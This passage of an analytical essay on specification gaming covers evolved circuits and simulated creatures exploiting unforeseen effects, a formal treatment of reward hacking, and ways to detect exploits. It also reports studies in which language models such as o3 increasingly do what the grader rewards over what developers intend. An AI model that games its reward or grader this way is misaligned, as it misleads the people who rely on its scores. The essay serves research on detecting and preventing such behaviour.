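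The designers' simplifications leave out many possible interactions between components. The 100 cells available to the tone discriminator form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, but only 180 of these are neighbours with wires between them. A designer working from the wiring diagram assumes that the other 4,770 pairs do not affect each other directly, and that neighbours affect each other only through their wires. At least the second assumption was false for the evolved circuit, because some cells affected how it worked even though no wire led from them to the output.

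Bird and Layzell similarly contrast engineering with "tinkering", the biologist François Jacob's description of natural evolution. Engineers insulate the parts of a system from each other to minimise unforeseen side effects, whereas a tinkerer uses whatever is available and may turn a side effect into a working part.

This argument explains why an engineer would not have designed these circuits, but it is much easier to predict that a search will use something outside the design rules than to design with it. Engineers know many of the assumptions behind their models and can ask what would happen if an assumption failed. Thompson expected evolution to use physical effects and suspected that the circuit might depend on one particular piece of silicon.

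Some engineers work outside the usual simplifications. Thompson mentions William Grey Walter, whose electromechanical "tortoises" of 1949 produced sophisticated behaviour from very few components, and Carver Mead, who designed analogue chips around the natural behaviour of semiconductors. The limits Thompson describes therefore come from a design method, and people can choose a different one.

His argument is strongest for the details. Even after examining the finished circuit, Thompson and Layzell could not identify the physical effect that recorded the length of a pulse, so it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that effect before the experiment.

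### Whether a simulation can contain an unknown channel

Bird and Layzell argue that a new sensor cannot evolve in a simulation. The experimenter has to program how each stimulus affects each sensor, and includes only the parts of the world that seem relevant, because simulating everything would take too much computation. These choices fix the possible interactions between a creature and its surroundings before evolution begins, and a new sensor would need an interaction that the experimenter had not specified.

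Bird and Layzell argue that choosing a stimulus from a finite list provided by a programmer is not the same as constructing a sensor, even if the sensor is new to the creature. They draw on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued that the world can be divided into ecological niches in infinitely many ways, and that only the presence of an organism shows which niches are real. They think the same is true of stimuli.

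A simulation's code can fix interactions in advance that nobody deliberately specified or knew about, so strategies in a simulation are not necessarily easier to foresee than strategies in hardware. For example, a creature could throw itself into the air by knocking two corners of its body together, and a soft robot could gain energy by sinking into the ground.

These exploits do not refute the claim about sensors, because they gave the creatures movement or energy, not information. PAIRED comes closer to refuting it, because its task-setting network appeared to distinguish the learner from its rival. But the network presumably used inputs the researchers had given it, just as Ofria's organisms recognised a test from their ordinary inputs. Bird and Layzell would probably classify both as new uses of an existing sensor.

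Their claim therefore holds in a narrow sense, since a simulated creature cannot detect radio waves if nothing in the program responds to them. But programmers may not know everything their simulator allows. The main advantage of a simulation is that they can investigate a surprising result afterwards by reading the code and repeating the run exactly. Robert Feldt found the cause of his impossibly gentle aircraft brake by checking the simulator, whereas Layzell could only infer that his circuits were picking up radio signals.

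### Scores that differ from what the designer wants

Even a designer who knew everything about the medium could write a flawed score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this problem mathematically. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward that the training uses. Let J₁(π) be the average total true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average total proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

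J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

Their main theorem shows that if policies can choose actions at random, with any probabilities, every pair of reward functions is hackable apart from two uninteresting exceptions. The exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same value.

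A choice between three actions shows how strict this is:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 3 | 3 |
| Always the second action | 2 | 1 |
| Always the third action | 0 | 0 |
| First or third action, with equal probability | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy ranks the three actions correctly, but it scores an even mix of the first and third actions above the second action (1.5 against 1), while the mix's true reward is lower (1.5 against 2). A policy that chooses the first action with probability p and otherwise the third averages 3p on both measures. The measures therefore disagree about whether this policy is better than the second action when 3p is between 1 and 2, so when p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

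The theorem depends on the fact that average reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later occasions counting for less. We can picture each policy as a point in space and each reward function as a slope. If two slopes do not rise in exactly the same direction, some step will always go up one and down the other. In the example, a proxy of 6, 4 and 0 would be safe because it is twice the true reward.

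Restricting the policies can remove the problem. Without random mixtures, the proxy in the example would be unhackable, and Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one useful unhackable pair. They describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, all of which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

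The theorem suggests that designers should almost always expect some conflict between the score and what they want. But it only proves that a bad switch exists, not that training would ever make it. In the three-action example, training on the proxy should lead to the first action, which also has the highest true reward.

Skalse and colleagues found that the problem remains even if one considers only policies that are nearly the best by the proxy. Suppose one policy chooses the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%, for a true reward of 2.9 and a proxy reward of 2.8. Another chooses the first action 95% of the time and the third 5%, and scores 2.85 on both. The worse policy still scores higher on the proxy, but the loss in true reward is only 0.05. The theorem covers harmless conflicts like this one as well as disastrous ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition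 is conservative, and leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what designers worry about. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy in the three-action example is not hackable by this definition, whatever the base policy, because the policy with the highest proxy reward also has the highest true reward. However, designers cannot apply the definition without knowing something about the policy that training will produce.

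Early results may not reveal the problem either. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner that many researchers had used. When Zhang and colleagues improved the optimisation in 2021, the runner began to turn cartwheels, which beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

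### How often surprises happen

Lehman and colleagues write that their anecdotes highlight "how common and widespread" surprising results are. The anecdotes come from many laboratories and types of experiment, which supports "widespread", but they provide little evidence for "common". The organisers used mailing lists for digital evolution researchers to ask for stories, received 90 and published 32. They did not ask how many experiments had gone as expected. Ninety surprises would be 9% of the total if the contributors had run 1,000 experiments, but 0.09% if they had run 100,000.

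The way these stories were selected could make surprises seem more or less common than they are. The organisers wanted memorable stories, and contributors became co-authors if their story was chosen, which gave people a reason to submit one. But Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat such results as obstacles, fix the bug and never publish the result, so many surprises may have gone unreported.

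Experiments with a known number of attempts provide better evidence, though only about the cases they tested. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. That rate is high, but Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to study reward hacking, so it does not apply to scores that designers have tried to get right.

The collection is also weak evidence about foresight, because the contributors described their expectations after they knew the results. In a better test, several people would study the score and the simulator before a run and write down which exploits they expect.

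### Predicting some strategies but not all

The claim that designers cannot foresee every strategy is different from the claim that they cannot foresee any. The cases support only the first. In several of them, the designers correctly predicted part of what happened:

| Experiment | What the designers expected | What they did not expect or could not identify |
|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | The circuit would use physical effects | The effect that recorded the length of a pulse |
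| Oscillators | A circuit might pick up the hum of the mains | Some circuits amplified radio signals instead |
| Hide-and-seek | Forts, and ramps as a way into them | Seekers riding on boxes |
| Competing robots | Robots would leave their lights off near food | Some robots reportedly hid their light behind the food |

The designers were better at predicting the type of strategy than the specific method. Layzell's precaution against mains hum could have led him to consider interference at higher frequencies, but he would still have had to guess which of many possible signals would matter and where it would come from.

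Systematic experiments may make it easier to predict types of behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks and observed what they pursued in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the agents' behaviour depended largely on salient features. A designer could therefore list the most salient features of the training tasks and ask what an agent would do if it pursued each of them. Such a list would be more useful for predicting unintended goals than for finding a rounding error in a simulator.

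Designers can also block strategies they have not predicted. Ofria's final fix for his copying programs also worked against strategies they had not yet evolved for evading a separate test. He only needed to recognise that the separate test was the weakness.

### Randomising what should not matter

In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, proposed minimal simulations as a general way to prevent robots from relying on a simulator's errors. The designer lists the few features of the real world that the robot's behaviour should depend on. The simulator models these features, with slight random variation so that the robot can tolerate inaccuracies. Everything else in the simulator varies so much from trial to trial that any robot relying on it will often fail.

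In one of Jakobi's experiments, a small robot drove along a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn towards that side at a junction. The controllers evolved in a crude simulation but also worked on a real robot. With this method, the designer only has to decide what the robot may use, and does not have to predict any exploit.

However, designers can randomise only the features they know about. Randomising the order of food and poison defeated the networks that exploited it, but somebody first had to notice that the order was regular. Some errors also survive randomisation. For example, the Euler method adds energy to an oscillation at every step length, so randomly varying the length of a simulator's time steps would not remove the error, and the designers would need a more accurate method.

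Varying real hardware has the same strengths and limits. Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips, at different temperatures and voltages, which should penalise a circuit that relies on the quirks of one chip. But in the original experiment, the integrator that measured the output responded slightly differently to the two tones, which gave a small score to useless circuits that merely copied their input. If all the chips were connected to the same type of integrator, such a circuit would receive that score on every chip.

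A simple calculation shows what variation can and cannot remove. Imagine ten training conditions and three strategies:

- A strategy that exploits one condition scores 1 there and 0.2 in the other nine.
- The intended strategy scores 0.9 in every condition.
- A strategy that exploits a fault common to all the conditions scores 1 in every condition.

If training uses only the condition that best suits the first strategy, both exploits beat the intended strategy. Over all ten conditions, the general exploit still averages 1 and beats the intended strategy, which in turn beats the narrow exploit's average of 0.28.

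### Using a search to find the bugs

Designers can also use the search itself to find faults, an approach suggested by Feldt's proposal to use evolution to find software bugs. They can run the search before they depend on its results, inspect the highest-scoring strategies, fix whatever those exploit and run it again. Sims did much the same when he corrected his simulator. The search can find faults that nobody would have thought to list, and it tends to find the ones that raise the score.

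It cannot show that no faults remain. If an exploit appears in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance of missing it in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The endless scoring bug in Q\*bert appeared in one of three training runs with the same settings. If the chance of it appearing in each run really is 1/3, three runs would miss it about 30% of the time and ten runs about 2% of the time. But if an exploit has a 1% chance of appearing in each run, ten runs would miss it about 90% of the time, and you would need roughly 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

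The length of the runs matters too. Even hundreds of hide-and-seek experiments would probably not have revealed box surfing if each had stopped after 100 million games. A stronger search may find something that weaker ones never reached, as happened with the cartwheeling runner. Somebody also has to recognise the exploit. That was easy with a score of nearly a million in Q\*bert, but a plausible reported speedup in a graphics kernel raises less suspicion.

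### When varied training favours the wrong strategy

Variation may also encourage a more general kind of exploit. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it expects the grader to score highly, even if that differs from the intended task.

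A rough count shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. In a single environment, all 1,000 can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the updates are divided equally among ten environments, only 100 can reinforce that trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. For the same reason, variety favours good general strategies, such as carefully following the user's instructions, as long as the graders reward them reliably.

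*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives a related reason to expect that reward-seeking should become more common as reinforcement learning continues. Tracking the grader reliably earns reward under almost any reward function. To test this prediction, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

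The result supports the idea that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from a single training run. It also does not test the prediction about variety, because it compares shorter with longer training rather than uniform with varied training.

The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it does not refute the original result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model seek reward enough for this test to detect.

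If the prediction about variety is correct, designers might try varying the graders as well as the environments. A model could then no longer earn reward everywhere by exploiting one grader's faults. But it could still do well by working out what each grader rewards, so varying the graders might not remove reward-seeking.
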